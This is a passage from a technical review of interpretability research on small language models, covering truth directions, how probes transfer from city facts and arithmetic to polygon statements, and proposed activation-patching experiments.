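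"A triangle has four sides" is harder to classify. An impossible event in their scheme might happen in a world with different natural laws, but no change to physics could give a triangle a fourth side. The statement seems closer to their definition of inconceivable, which covers fundamental errors of meaning or concept. But their inconceivable sentences contain the wrong kind of word, such as "yesterday" after "cooled a drink with". "Four" is the right kind of word before "sides", and readers can understand the statement and see that it is false.

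False definitions therefore need their own category, for statements that make sense but could not be true in any world. True definitions don't fit the existing categories well either, because a statement like "A triangle has three sides" must be true, which is stronger than being possible and common.

Derived facts can behave differently from definitions. "The angles of a triangle add up to 200 degrees" is false on a flat surface but true of some triangles drawn on a sphere. This claim fits the "impossible" category better, because it would be true if space had a different shape.

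Lepori and colleagues found that the direction separating impossible from inconceivable sentences correlated with how easily people could picture the scene. Nobody can picture a four-sided triangle, so the false definition might fall on the inconceivable side, but its ordinary wording might place it among the improbable sentences. A researcher could test this in Gemma-2-2B by scoring polygon sentences on the published directions. They would need to compare the results with scores for true general statements, because the directions came from sentences about events and the change of sentence type alone could shift the scores.

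### Why predicting words could reward tracking truth

A language model's training rewards it for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Tracking truth could still improve its predictions if, as Ravfogel and colleagues suggest, true statements tend to occur near other true ones.

Suppose 90% of pages give the correct number of sides for every polygon, while on the rest each number is picked at random from three to eight. A page begins "A triangle has four sides. A hexagon has". The error shows that this page's numbers are random, so the probability that the next word is "six" is 1/6, or about 0.17. A model that ignored the error would estimate it as 0.9 + 0.1/6 ≈ 0.92. If the first sentence had been correct, the probability would have been about 0.98. Representing whether the first statement was true therefore helps a model predict the second, even though the two concern different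 shapes.

If a share ρ of pages is correct and there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of page it is reduces the average surprisal of the second answer by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The advantage is 1 bit when half the pages are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The one-layer model still developed a separation when 99.9% of the training sequences were correct, but it took longer. When every sequence was correct, the fully trained model never developed one.

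The order of events during training also fits this explanation. After memorising the facts, the one-layer model at first gave the correct second answer a probability near 1, even when the first statement was false. It began to lower that probability at about the time true and false sequences became linearly separable, which suggests that it had begun to use the distinction in its predictions.

The true and false sequences in this experiment did not differ in style, so the model had to compare the answer it read with the one it had memorised. But "truth" here means the answer that appeared most often with the subject during training. If most training pages gave a heptagon six sides, the same mechanism would mark "six" as true and "seven" as false. The mechanism therefore explains how a model could detect conflict with its own memory, rather than just unusual wording, but not how it could detect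 truth independently of the training text.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with statements about the languages people speak and found that false statements lowered the probability of the next correct answer. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and later layers. Adding three times the difference between the mean true and mean false activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements.

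The drop in probability after false statements might occur because they are surprising, since any surprising text could make a model less confident. A researcher could test this with true but unusual statements, for example by comparing predictions for "A triangle has" after "A hexagon has nine diagonals" and after "A hexagon has six diagonals". If the model tracks truth, it should be more confident after the first sentence, even though "hexagon" and "six" are the more familiar pair. This test would work only for a model that can correctly give the number of diagonals in a hexagon.

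### Could the signal be an accidental combination?

Even a direction that passes the negation test may not represent truth. A polygon sentence is true if its shape and number match or if it contains "not", but not both. This is an XOR, and linear probes could read XORs in experiments from the online discussion mentioned earlier. Some of those experiments combined "true" or "false" with "banana" or "shed" after random text. If a probe can read such arbitrary combinations, its ability to read the combination of matching and "not" is weak evidence that the model tracks truth.

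If such combinations are only accidental traces, as one participant suggested, they would probably be small. Suppose a match between shape and number shifts the activation equally far in affirmative and negated sentences, but in directions 15 degrees apart. True and false sentences would then still differ, by about 13% as much as matching and non-matching sentences do. A logistic probe could use this difference if the activations varied little for other reasons.

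The size of the effect would be more informative than a probe's accuracy. A truth difference about as large as the matching difference would be hard to dismiss as an accident. As a control, a researcher could add an irrelevant phrase, "Alice said that", to half the sentences and fit a probe to the combination of matching and that phrase. If a probe could read this arbitrary combination as easily as truth, the truth probe's success would be little evidence that the model represents truth.

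The objection also has less support for small models, because the evidence from Pythia-70m was weak. But that model may be too small to show the effect, and nobody in the discussion appears to have established how common such combinations are in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

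## Does a truth direction learned on other facts work for geometry?

A truth direction learned on other facts probably works for side counts that a model has memorised, and probably less well for facts that the model has to work out, such as some angle sums. Nobody appears to have published a test on shapes, so the evidence comes from directions that researchers fitted on one kind of statement, such as city locations, and tested on another. Most detailed figures are for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, though several studies also cover small models.

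### The transfer test

A researcher would fit a direction w on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", then use it unchanged to compute the score w·x for each polygon sentence. The activation x has to come from the same layer as in fitting, and again from the final full stop. The fitting data contain no polygons, so this test avoids the main weakness of a probe fitted on six names, which is that it can memorise which numbers go with which shapes.

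The 36 polygon sentences contain 60 minimal pairs, and the test score is the number of pairs in which the true sentence scores higher. As in the earlier test with triangles and squares, a direction that only added a shape term to a number term would do no better than guessing, getting exactly 30 pairs right. A score well above 30 would mean that the direction responds to the combination of shape and number.

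If a truth direction learned from statements about cities also works for geometry, that would suggest that the model represents true statements about both in a similar way. But the direction could be tracking word association instead of truth, since "Paris" is associated with "France" much as "triangle" is with "three". The test therefore also needs negated sentences, such as "A triangle does not have three sides", which are false even though they contain the associated words.

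A result near 30 could mean that geometry has its own truth direction, that the model doesn't know the side counts, or that the researcher chose the wrong layer. Asking the model for the side counts would check the second explanation. To check the first, the researcher could fit a new direction on some of the polygons and test it on the rest. If that direction worked and the city direction didn't, the model would contain the information, but along a different direction. A result far below 30 would mean that the city direction usually classifies true polygon sentences as false and false ones as true.

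### From number comparisons to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark ran tests of this kind in *The Geometry of Truth*, using Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, they fitted probes on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and scored them on statements about what Spanish words mean. When the fitting data included both "larger than" and "smaller than", every type of probe was right more than 95% of the time in the two larger models. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so this is good evidence of a shared direction in those models.

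Transfer improved with model size. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the number comparisons along their main axes of variation, the 7-billion-parameter model grouped them by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true from false, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The largest model separated true from false along the same direction for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, while mid-sized models may represent something like close association.

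Adding opposite statements to the fitting data also improved transfer, even to sentences of a very different form. A probe fitted on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements can't rely on a large first number, because a large first number tends to make "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false.

The shared direction reflects more than sentence probability. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes on ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes could tell true from false Spanish translations, where true statements tend to be more probable, but did worse than chance on some data sets where true statements tend to be less probable. For negated translations, the correlation between truth and log probability in the largest model was −0.89.

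Two differences limit how far this result applies to side counts. The comparisons used numbers between 51 and 99, because an earlier model placed "one" and "ten" much further apart than "fifty" and "sixty". Side counts from three to eight fall in the range where that model spaced numbers more widely, so differences between number words may obscure a truth direction more easily. The smallest model tested was also larger than any small model considered here. Extending the size trend downwards would predict little transfer in a model with 2 billion parameters, but later results make that prediction doubtful.

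### From cities to sums

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested transfer across nine tasks of increasing difficulty in four instruction-tuned models. Two of the models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, are small, but most of the published figures are for Llama 3.1 8B. The table pairs six of the tasks with similar statements about polygons that the study did not test.

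| Task | Example | Similar polygon statement |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | A hexagon has six sides. |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | A hexagon does not have five sides. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | A triangle has three sides and a hexagon has six. |
| Counting | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Exactly 2 of these shapes have four sides: triangle, square, hexagon, rhombus, octagon. |
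| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | (6 − 2) × 180 = 720 |

The other tasks involved counting over two cities, counting for two countries at once, and sums with three operations. False sums were wrong by at most 10, so the size of the answer didn't show which sums were false.

Whether a probe worked on negated sentences depended heavily on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe fitted on sentences about single cities was almost perfect on other such sentences from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUC on negated sentences about cities was about 0, so it ranked nearly every false sentence above every true one. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

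Poulis and colleagues explain this with the two directions from *Truth is Universal*, one for truth in general and one whose meaning reverses after "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer used in *Truth is Universal*, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. They conclude that the earlier finding of two equally important directions describes a transition between layers.

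They also say that early probes mainly capture whether a sentence contains "not". These probes more likely capture whether the city and country match. A direction that only registered "not" would give all negated sentences the same score, so its AUC on those sentences would be 0.5 instead of 0.

The transition may come later in other models. Vicidomini tested the affirmative axis from layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it ranked most negated sentences backwards. A researcher who transferred a city direction to polygons at a single layer could easily pick a layer where the direction still reflects matching.

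### Where transfer breaks down

In Llama 3.1 8B, the single-city direction transferred well to negated facts and pairs of facts, but not to counting over longer lists. A probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, barely better than guessing. A probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about the answer that the first probe didn't detect.

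When a list has only two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country instead of counting. Poulis and colleagues varied the number of cities, fitting and testing each probe on lists of the same length. Performance dropped sharply from two cities to three, then only slightly more with four or five. This suggests that counting itself causes the difficulty. Longer lists also make longer sentences, but a gradual effect of sentence length would not explain the sudden drop.

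Probes had a similar limit on arithmetic. A probe fitted on single operations worked well on other single operations, much less well on two operations, and worse still on three. A probe fitted on two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on three.

Some of these failures may have occurred simply because the models couldn't answer the questions, since no direction can represent a truth value that the model hasn't worked out. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer them. With one of the prompts, even a probe fitted on sums with three operations had an AUC of only 0.59 on other sums of that kind.

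A probe fitted on single operations transferred much better to city facts, with an average AUC of 0.96 at layer 25 on the three simplest kinds of city statement. The direction for checking 37 + 15 therefore overlaps with the one for recalling where Paris is. This is encouraging for polygons, whose facts involve both numbers and recall, but it doesn't establish that a direction fitted on cities would work equally well on single operations.

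All four models showed the limit on difficulty and strong transfer among the simple city statements. That is evidence against extending the Llama-2 size trend to newer small models. But the simple statements are all about cities, so transfer among them is a weaker test than transfer from numbers to Spanish words.

### Asking the model to judge

The results also changed when the prompt asked for a judgment. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and took the activation at the last token. For simple city statements, the truth directions fitted with the question were almost at right angles to those fitted without it. Different wordings of the question produced similar directions.

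Asking the question improved transfer from arithmetic to the simple city statements. The AUC rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes fitted on one operation, and reached 0.96 for probes fitted on two operations, which had transferred poorly before. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly for probes fitted on the counting tasks.

This improvement may occur because the probe reads the word the model is about to write, rather than because the underlying truth directions became more alike. After "Answer:", that word is likely to be one such as "yes" or "no", whatever the subject. Two controls fit this explanation. Removing "Answer:" but keeping the question made the directions again resemble those fitted without any question. Replacing the question with four unrelated words but keeping "Answer:" left transfer much as it had been without a prompt.

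For polygons, a truth direction fitted on prompts that include the question would show that a model can judge whether a statement is true. A direction fitted on plain statements would be better evidence of what the model represents as it reads, so the two shouldn't be mixed. The question format also suits instruction-trained models better than GPT-2, which may not treat the question as a request for a judgment.

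### Is an angle sum recalled or computed?

"A hexagon has six sides" is most similar to a single-city fact. A model that has learned this fact can retrieve the number without counting, so these studies give some reason to expect a truth direction to transfer.

The model may have memorised that the angles of a hexagon sum to 720 degrees, in which case the statement is another single fact. If it has to apply the angle-sum formula instead, it must first recall the number of sides. That is one more step than in the two-operation arithmetic problems, where transfer was already weak.

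Testing a less familiar polygon would help distinguish the two. The angles of a 17-sided polygon sum to 15 × 180 = 2,700 degrees, which few texts are likely to mention. If a city direction worked for the hexagon but not for the 17-sided polygon, the model would probably be recalling the hexagon's sum. The researcher would have to check that the model can produce 2,700, which many small models probably can't do without writing out the steps.

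The layer at which true and false statements separate could also help show whether the model recalls a fact or computes it. In Llama 3.1 8B, true and false statements about cities separated in early to middle layers, while arithmetic and longer counting tasks separated much later. If "720 degrees" separated at about the same layer as "six sides", that would suggest recall. A later separation would be more ambiguous, because a rare memorised fact might also take more layers to retrieve.

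### A map of truth directions

Part III of Vicidomini's preprint compares truth directions across many kinds of recalled fact. For each of 33 relations in CounterFact, such as mother tongue and official language, Vicidomini used 60 minimal pairs to find the main axis of the differences. Vicidomini then measured the cosine similarity between every two axes, which gave 528 similarities for each of 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters.

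The axes of two models can't be compared directly because the models use different activation spaces. Vicidomini instead correlated the models' tables of similarities between axes. For example, if mother tongue and official language have similar axes in one model, the correlation reflects whether they also do in the other.

Sampling error lowers such a correlation, so he repeated the measurement for each model with different samples of sentences. If a model's repeated tables correlate at r_A, and another model's at r_B, the highest correlation to expect between the two models is

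ceiling = √(r_A · r_B)

With r_A = 0.80 and r_B = 0.90, the ceiling is about 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.68 would then give a corrected agreement of 0.68 / 0.85 = 0.80.

All 91 pairs of models had positive agreement, with a corrected mean of 0.798 and a range from 0.488 to 0.983. These figures use only the relations on which both models' axes had an AUC above 0.6. Models from the same family agreed slightly more (0.861) than models from different families (0.786).

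High agreement between models doesn't mean that a direction transfers between facts. Suppose three similarities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one model and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in another. The two sets of values correlate perfectly, but transfer would be weak in the first model and much stronger in the second.

Another of Vicidomini's measurements is closer to the question of transfer. SVD doesn't determine which end of an axis is true, so the sign of the similarity between two axes can be arbitrary. With three axes, reversing one changes the sign of two similarities, so the product of all three stays the same. If the product is negative, no choice of ends can make all three axes point broadly the same way. The share of triples with a negative product would be zero if every relation had the same direction, and about half if the directions were random.

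The share was 5% in Gemma-2-2B, 19% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 31% in OLMo-2-1B. The relations therefore seem to have much of their structure in common but not a single direction, and the models differ considerably. In OLMo, only 13 of the 33 relations passed the AUC threshold, so many of its conflicts may come from facts it hasn't learned. The instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B had the lowest share, at 2%, although its table agreed least with the other models' tables.

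Some of the agreement may reflect word meaning rather than truth. Mother tongue, languages spoken and official language all have language names as answers, so SVD could find similar axes for them just because each pair swaps one language for another. The AUC threshold reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Vicidomini's controls don't settle the question. The average agreement was only 0.027 in an early layer, but little of the answer's meaning may have reached the full stop by then. At the embedding layer, the full stop has the same embedding in every sentence, so all the pair differences are zero, and an SVD of zeros would probably return the same default direction for every relation. That would explain why all 528 similarities were exactly 1 there, which Vicidomini takes as evidence that the arrangement does not exist at that layer.

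All 33 relations concern recalled facts. The preprint ends with a prediction about computed facts but doesn't test it. The proposed pairs change the operation and keep the numbers fixed, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4". Vicidomini predicts that arithmetic will fit into the arrangement, with an agreement that is positive but below 0.798. Either an axis at right angles to the others or an agreement of 0.798 or more would count against the prediction. He expects small models to manage single-digit arithmetic and little else.

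In Llama 3.1 8B, a truth direction learned on single sums transferred well to city facts. This makes a completely separate arithmetic axis less likely, although that model is larger and the method was different. A researcher could add polygon side counts and angle sums to the table as two more relations. If the side-count axis resembled the axes for recalled facts and the angle-sum axis resembled the one for arithmetic, that would be some evidence that the model handles the two relations differently.

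### Sentences that are neither true nor false

A direction that runs only from false to true has no obvious place for "A blarn has six sides", where "blarn" is an invented word. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* studied this problem in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its statements are about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, and some use made-up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

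The researchers let two-class probes abstain by treating a statement as "neither" when the probe's calibrated output didn't single out true or false. The probes still often confidently labelled made-up statements true or false, and they transferred poorly to other subjects. A new method with separate probes for true, false and neither did better in both respects.

This is weaker evidence against two-class directions than it may appear, because the score covers all three classes and the two-class probes were fitted without any made-up statements. A direction could rank true statements above false ones in every subject and still score poorly because it misclassified made-up statements, such as those containing "Staakess". The 36 polygon sentences are all either true or false, so only the ranking matters for them.

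The paper's claim that truth and falsehood are not encoded symmetrically is based on the finding that the "true" and "false" directions are not opposites. This can happen even if true and false statements are mirror images. Suppose the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0), and the average made-up one at (0, 3). The direction from the midpoint of the other two averages to the true average is (1.5, −1.5), and the corresponding direction for false statements is (−1.5, −1.5). These are at right angles because both also point away from the made-up statements. The result is good evidence that unfamiliar names have a separate effect, but not that truth and falsehood are asymmetric.

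That separate effect could matter for rare shapes. "An enneagon has nine sides" is true, but "enneagon" may be so rare in a small model's training data that the model processes it like an invented word. A transfer test that included such shapes could fail because the model hasn't learned the facts about them. Comparing activations for rare shape names with those for invented names would help detect this.

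In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much a probe's boundary depends on the labels. They used the same three subjects and the new probing method from *The Trilemma of Truth*, so the two studies are not fully independent. They first fitted a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled one group of the others as true and refitted the probe. The models' activations stayed the same throughout.

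Up to 40% of the probe's truth judgments changed when made-up statements counted as true, and judgments about word definitions changed most. At most 8.2% changed when statements from fiction counted as true, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference more to how familiar the names are than to linguistic form.

Their data allow other explanations. The word definitions include 3,500 made-up statements but only 2,469 true ones, so relabelling changed most of the "true" class. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 2,448 fictional definitions had a much smaller effect. But the fictional names have distinctive spelling, while the made-up names resemble real ones, so a probe may fit the fictional group more easily without changing its other classifications.

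Some geometric statements are true under one definition and false under another, such as "a parallelogram is a trapezoid." A researcher who includes them could fit the probe once under each definition and count how many of its classifications of side-count statements change. If many change, the direction depends too much on the choice of definition to support claims about side counts. A simpler option is to leave disputed statements out of the fitting data.

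### Can any single probe define truth?

Jansma (2026) objects on theoretical grounds that no single probe can define truth. A familiar paradox leads to the similar conclusion that no probe can label every English sentence correctly. The sentence "The probe labels this sentence false" is true if the probe labels it false and false if the probe labels it true, so either label is wrong.

Adding a third label, "neither", doesn't solve the problem. If the probe gave that label to the sentence "The probe does not label this sentence true", the sentence would be true, but the probe would not have labelled it true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved a precise version of this limit for formal languages that can express enough arithmetic.

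The paradox depends on sentences that refer to their own labels, and "A triangle has three sides" isn't one of them. A finite list of polygon sentences certainly has a correct set of labels. Tarski also proved that a mechanical procedure can decide every statement in elementary Euclidean geometry, which covers points, lines and distances but can't make general claims about all whole numbers. The objection therefore rules out a universal truth probe, but not one that works for simple facts about shapes. Experiments must still test whether a small model's activations separate true and false sentences about shapes along a line.

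## Does the model use these encodings when it answers?

A small model may use an encoding of side counts when it answers, but no published experiment seems to have tested this by changing the model's activation for a shape. The closest experiments concern birth years, chemical elements and the locations of cities. Some changed a model's answers in the expected direction, but the clearest results come from models with at least 13 billion parameters.

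### Why readable information may do nothing

A model could encode a shape's side count without using it to answer. After "A triangle has", an attention head might raise the probability of "three" through a simple word-pair rule, while the feed-forward part at "triangle" adds a "three-sided" component that no later layer uses. A probe would find the side count and the model would answer correctly, but the component would not affect the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

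*Before the Choice* (2026) cites two studies from 2021 on this problem. Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can score highly on properties a model doesn't need for its task, and Elazar and colleagues removed properties to find out which affect behaviour. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe of the final layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the cases the model got wrong, about 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

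Truth probes have the same weakness. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a larger model, into sparse autoencoder features. It ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and then by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

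### Three ways to change an activation

Each intervention changes x, the activation at one token and layer, and the remaining layers then run as usual. Here d is a direction of length 1, and y is an activation from another run. The last column shows the result of each change when x = (−2, 5) and d = (1, 0).

| Intervention | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction | x′ = x + αd | (1, 5) if α = 3 |
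| Removing a direction | x′ = x − (x·d)d | (0, 5) |
| Copying an activation | x′ = y | (1, 4) if y = (1, 4) |

Adding a direction tests whether strengthening the property it encodes changes the answer. α sets how much of the direction is added, and this amount should again stay within the usual distance between shapes.

Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) removes several perpendicular directions, stored as the columns of a matrix V, using the formula x′ = x − VVᵀx. Removal sets the score along each direction to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If triangles scored 10 on a side-count direction and octagons scored 20, zero would be far outside the range of scores for real shapes. Setting the score to the average for the six shapes would be safer.

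The property may also survive along other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe after each removal and removed that probe's direction too. With only six polygon names, this could remove too much, because their vectors differ in at most five dimensions. After five rounds, there might be nothing left to distinguish a triangle from an octagon, and a wrong answer would then be weak evidence about whether the model uses the number of sides in particular.

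Subtracting the component twice moves the activation to the opposite side, from (−2, 5) to (2, 5) in the example. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) did this in BERT to make singular subjects look plural and plural ones look singular. If verb accuracy fell to about 0%, the intervention had reversed the subject's grammatical number, whereas a fall to about 50% meant it had erased the number but not necessarily replaced it. For polygons, if the model answered "six" after its activation for "triangle" was edited, that would indicate that the edit had written in a new side count. If the model gave its default number, that would indicate only that the edit had removed the old count.

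Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, without needing a direction. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, illustrates it on GPT-2 by copying activations from a run on "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of Spain is". The drawback is that a full copy transfers everything in the activation, including traces of spelling and word frequency.

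### From triangle to hexagon

To try this on shapes, a researcher would run "A hexagon has this many sides:" and save the activation at the shape token after every layer. They would then run "A triangle has this many sides:" and replace the activation at "triangle" with the saved one from the same layer, trying one layer at a time. The model must first answer both unmodified prompts correctly.

Let s = log P(six) − log P(three), using the probabilities after the colon. The effect of a copy is

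E = (s_copied − s_triangle) / (s_hexagon − s_triangle)

If s is −4 for the triangle prompt, 3 for the hexagon prompt and 1.25 after copying, then E = (1.25 − (−4)) / (3 − (−4)) = 5.25/7 = 0.75. The answer changes from "three" to "six" when s rises above zero, if no other number word is more likely.

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) uses a similar score for addition problems, |o* − o| / |o′ − o|, where o is the original answer, o′ is the answer to the other problem and o* is the answer after copying. The absolute values would be a problem here because they hide the direction of the change. If the original answer were three and the other answer six, a copy that changed the answer to zero would score |0 − 3| / |6 − 3| = 1, the same as one that changed it to six.

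If both names are single tokens, E must be 1 at the start of the curve and 0 at the end. Copying the embedding is equivalent to typing "hexagon", while copying after the last layer can't affect the answer because no attention remains to carry the change to the colon. The useful result is the layer where E falls. If E stays near 1 until layer 8 of GPT-2 small, later tokens must still depend on information that attention copies from the shape token after that layer. If E falls at layer 2, attention has probably copied the necessary information by then. That information may be only the word's identity, and the model may work out the number at a later token.

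If GPT-2 splits "hexagon" into several tokens, the early part of the curve changes. Copying only the last token's embedding would leave out "hex", so E might start low, rise as attention combines the tokens, and fall again later. Using "rectangle" avoids this problem because it is a single token, like "triangle". The answer should then change from three to four.

The experiment also needs controls. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) describes three: copying a prompt's activation back into the same prompt, copying an activation from a mismatched example, and overwriting an unrelated part of the prompt. For polygons, the mismatched example could be an unrelated word such as "sandwich". "Insect" would be a harder test, because insects have six legs but no particular number of sides.

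| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Hexagon" raises "six" and "sandwich" doesn't | The copied activation contains something specific that leads to "six" |
| "Hexagon" and "sandwich" both raise "six" | "Six" is the model's default number |
| "Hexagon" and "insect" both raise "six" | The model may use a link to the number six, whatever it counts |
| "Hexagon" lowers "three" but doesn't raise "six" | The copy disrupts the answer without supplying a usable side count |

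Even the first result would not establish that the model uses the direction a probe found. For that, the researcher could copy only the component along the probe's direction:

x′ = x + ((y − x)·d)d

This gives the triangle the hexagon's score on the side-count direction d and leaves everything else unchanged. If the answer still changed to "six", that would show that d itself affects the answer. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might encode the count along a curve or in several directions at once.

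### Changing a birth year

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, researchers used data on 1,000 people to find directions for birth years in Llama-2-13B, then added these directions to the model's activations for 100 others. The model normally answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. As the researchers added more of one direction, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012. Subtracting the direction gave years as early as 1880. The size of the edits stayed within the range found in the fitting data.

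Some directions worked less smoothly. Subtracting the one most closely correlated with birth years first produced answers of 1887 and 1882, then 1619, and later years in the 1800s again. For the population of Zittau, a German town, the answer rose from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The last two figures are roughly the populations of China and the world, so the change may have pushed the model towards familiar numbers instead of along an even scale.

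Polygons would allow a stricter check. If a side-count direction works as a scale, adding increasing amounts of it to "triangle" should produce "four" and "five" before "six". A direction that only made a triangle more like a hexagon would not necessarily produce the intermediate answers.

Copying activations between prompts has changed which word a model translates. In an example from *RomanLens* (2025), researchers copy the activation for "elephant" into a prompt that translates "sun". The model produces the word for elephant if they copy at layers 0 to 15, and the word for sun if they copy later. The triangle experiment should look for the same kind of crossover. Lei and Cooper's intervention on chemical elements was closer to a test of side counts because the answers were numbers, but their model had 70 billion parameters. The interventions on the addition helix also changed numerical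 answers, though in arithmetic problems.

### How a fact reaches the end of the sentence

The triangle design is based on an account of factual recall from 2022 and 2023. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues disrupted the name of a sentence's subject, then restored individual activations to see which ones brought back the correct answer. Feed-forward parts at the subject's last token were especially important. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva and colleagues argue that early feed-forward layers add many related properties to the subject token's representation, and that attention later carries the requested property to the end of the prompt.

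Both studies included GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, so the account has some support in small models. For a triangle, it predicts that attention from the colon selects the number from the properties that early layers have added. Copying at the shape token should therefore work only in early layers, and copying at the colon only in later ones.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) later found this shift in a larger model, OLMo-2-13B. It copied activations between sentences such as "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", which the model had to restate in the passive. Copying worked at the subject in earlier layers and at the final token in later ones. This supports the idea that attention carries information forward, but the answer was already in the prompt, so the test provides no evidence about retrieving facts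 from parameters.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) offers a partial comparison in GPT-2 small by copying activations between contexts that gave the same word different meanings. Copying changed the model's predictions much more in late layers than in early ones, where it had little effect. The expected pattern for "triangle" and "hexagon" is the reverse, probably because an ambiguous word starts with the same embedding in both contexts and only later layers add the difference.

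Model size can also affect the result. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers copied the activation of a line's last word to change the rhyme in the next line, for example from "bliss" to "joy". This had little effect in the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The effect became clear at 4 billion parameters, with a peak of 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.72), and reached 0.74 at 32 billion. The test used only five word pairs, and planning a rhyme is harder than recalling a common fact. Still, a copying result from a larger model may not hold for GPT-2 small.

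### What builds and weakens the truth axis

In Part II of his preprint, Vicidomini investigates which parts of small models create the separation between true and false sentences. For each of 14 models, he found the layer where the truth axis worked best, then tested the attention and feed-forward outputs separately. Attention had the higher AUC in every model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, attention scored 0.845, compared with 0.734 for the feed-forward part and 0.792 for the whole residual stream.

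This fits the account of factual recall, since any difference at the full stop has to arrive through attention. The feed-forward layers there can only process what attention has already brought, but those at the token that names the subject could still have retrieved the fact earlier.

After that layer, the feed-forward part tends to move true sentences towards the false side of the axis, relative to false sentences. Vicidomini first thought this reversal happened just after the best layer, but found it moved whenever he fitted the axis at another layer. An axis fitted to a layer's output already contains that layer's feed-forward contribution, which makes the contribution look helpful. When he fitted the axis just before the feed-forward part instead, the reversal appeared within the same layer in most of the models he tested.

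To measure the effect, he switched off one part at a time in the three layers after the best one and then fitted a new axis. The table gives the AUC at the end of those layers for four of the nine models.

| Model | Unchanged | Feed-forward off | Attention off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.712 | 0.815 | 0.708 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.551 | 0.744 | 0.531 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.740 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
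| OLMo-2-1B | 0.555 | 0.664 | 0.527 |

Switching off the feed-forward parts raised the AUC in all nine models. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUC reached only 0.757 along the original axis, so part of the gain came from a different direction.

A narrower test left the feed-forward part on and removed only the component of its output f that was parallel to the truth axis v:

f′ = f − (f·v)v

This raised the AUC in 17 of 18 tests across six models, by an average of 0.014. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The improvement is small, and Vicidomini notes that it accounts for little of the decline after the best layer. The reported p-value of 0.00007 treats the 18 tests as independent, although several came from each model.

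The random control is also weak. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/2,048 of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A better control would remove another direction that the feed-forward part contributes strongly to.

Keeping only the parallel component lowered the AUC by 0.021 to 0.033 in three models, more than the average gain from the narrower test. Later layers therefore seem to use some of what the feed-forward part adds in other directions.

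All these results measure how easily an axis separates true from false sentences. Vicidomini did not test whether the interventions changed the models' answers. An ordinary model only has to predict how the text continues after a full stop, so a weaker truth axis does not necessarily make it less accurate about triangles.

### Changing how a model judges a statement

Marks and Tegmark did measure answers in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave Llama-2 models two labelled examples, followed by a statement and the words "This statement is:". In the first experiment, the statement placed Chicago in Canada, and they copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Three groups of activations shifted the answer towards "TRUE": those at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt.

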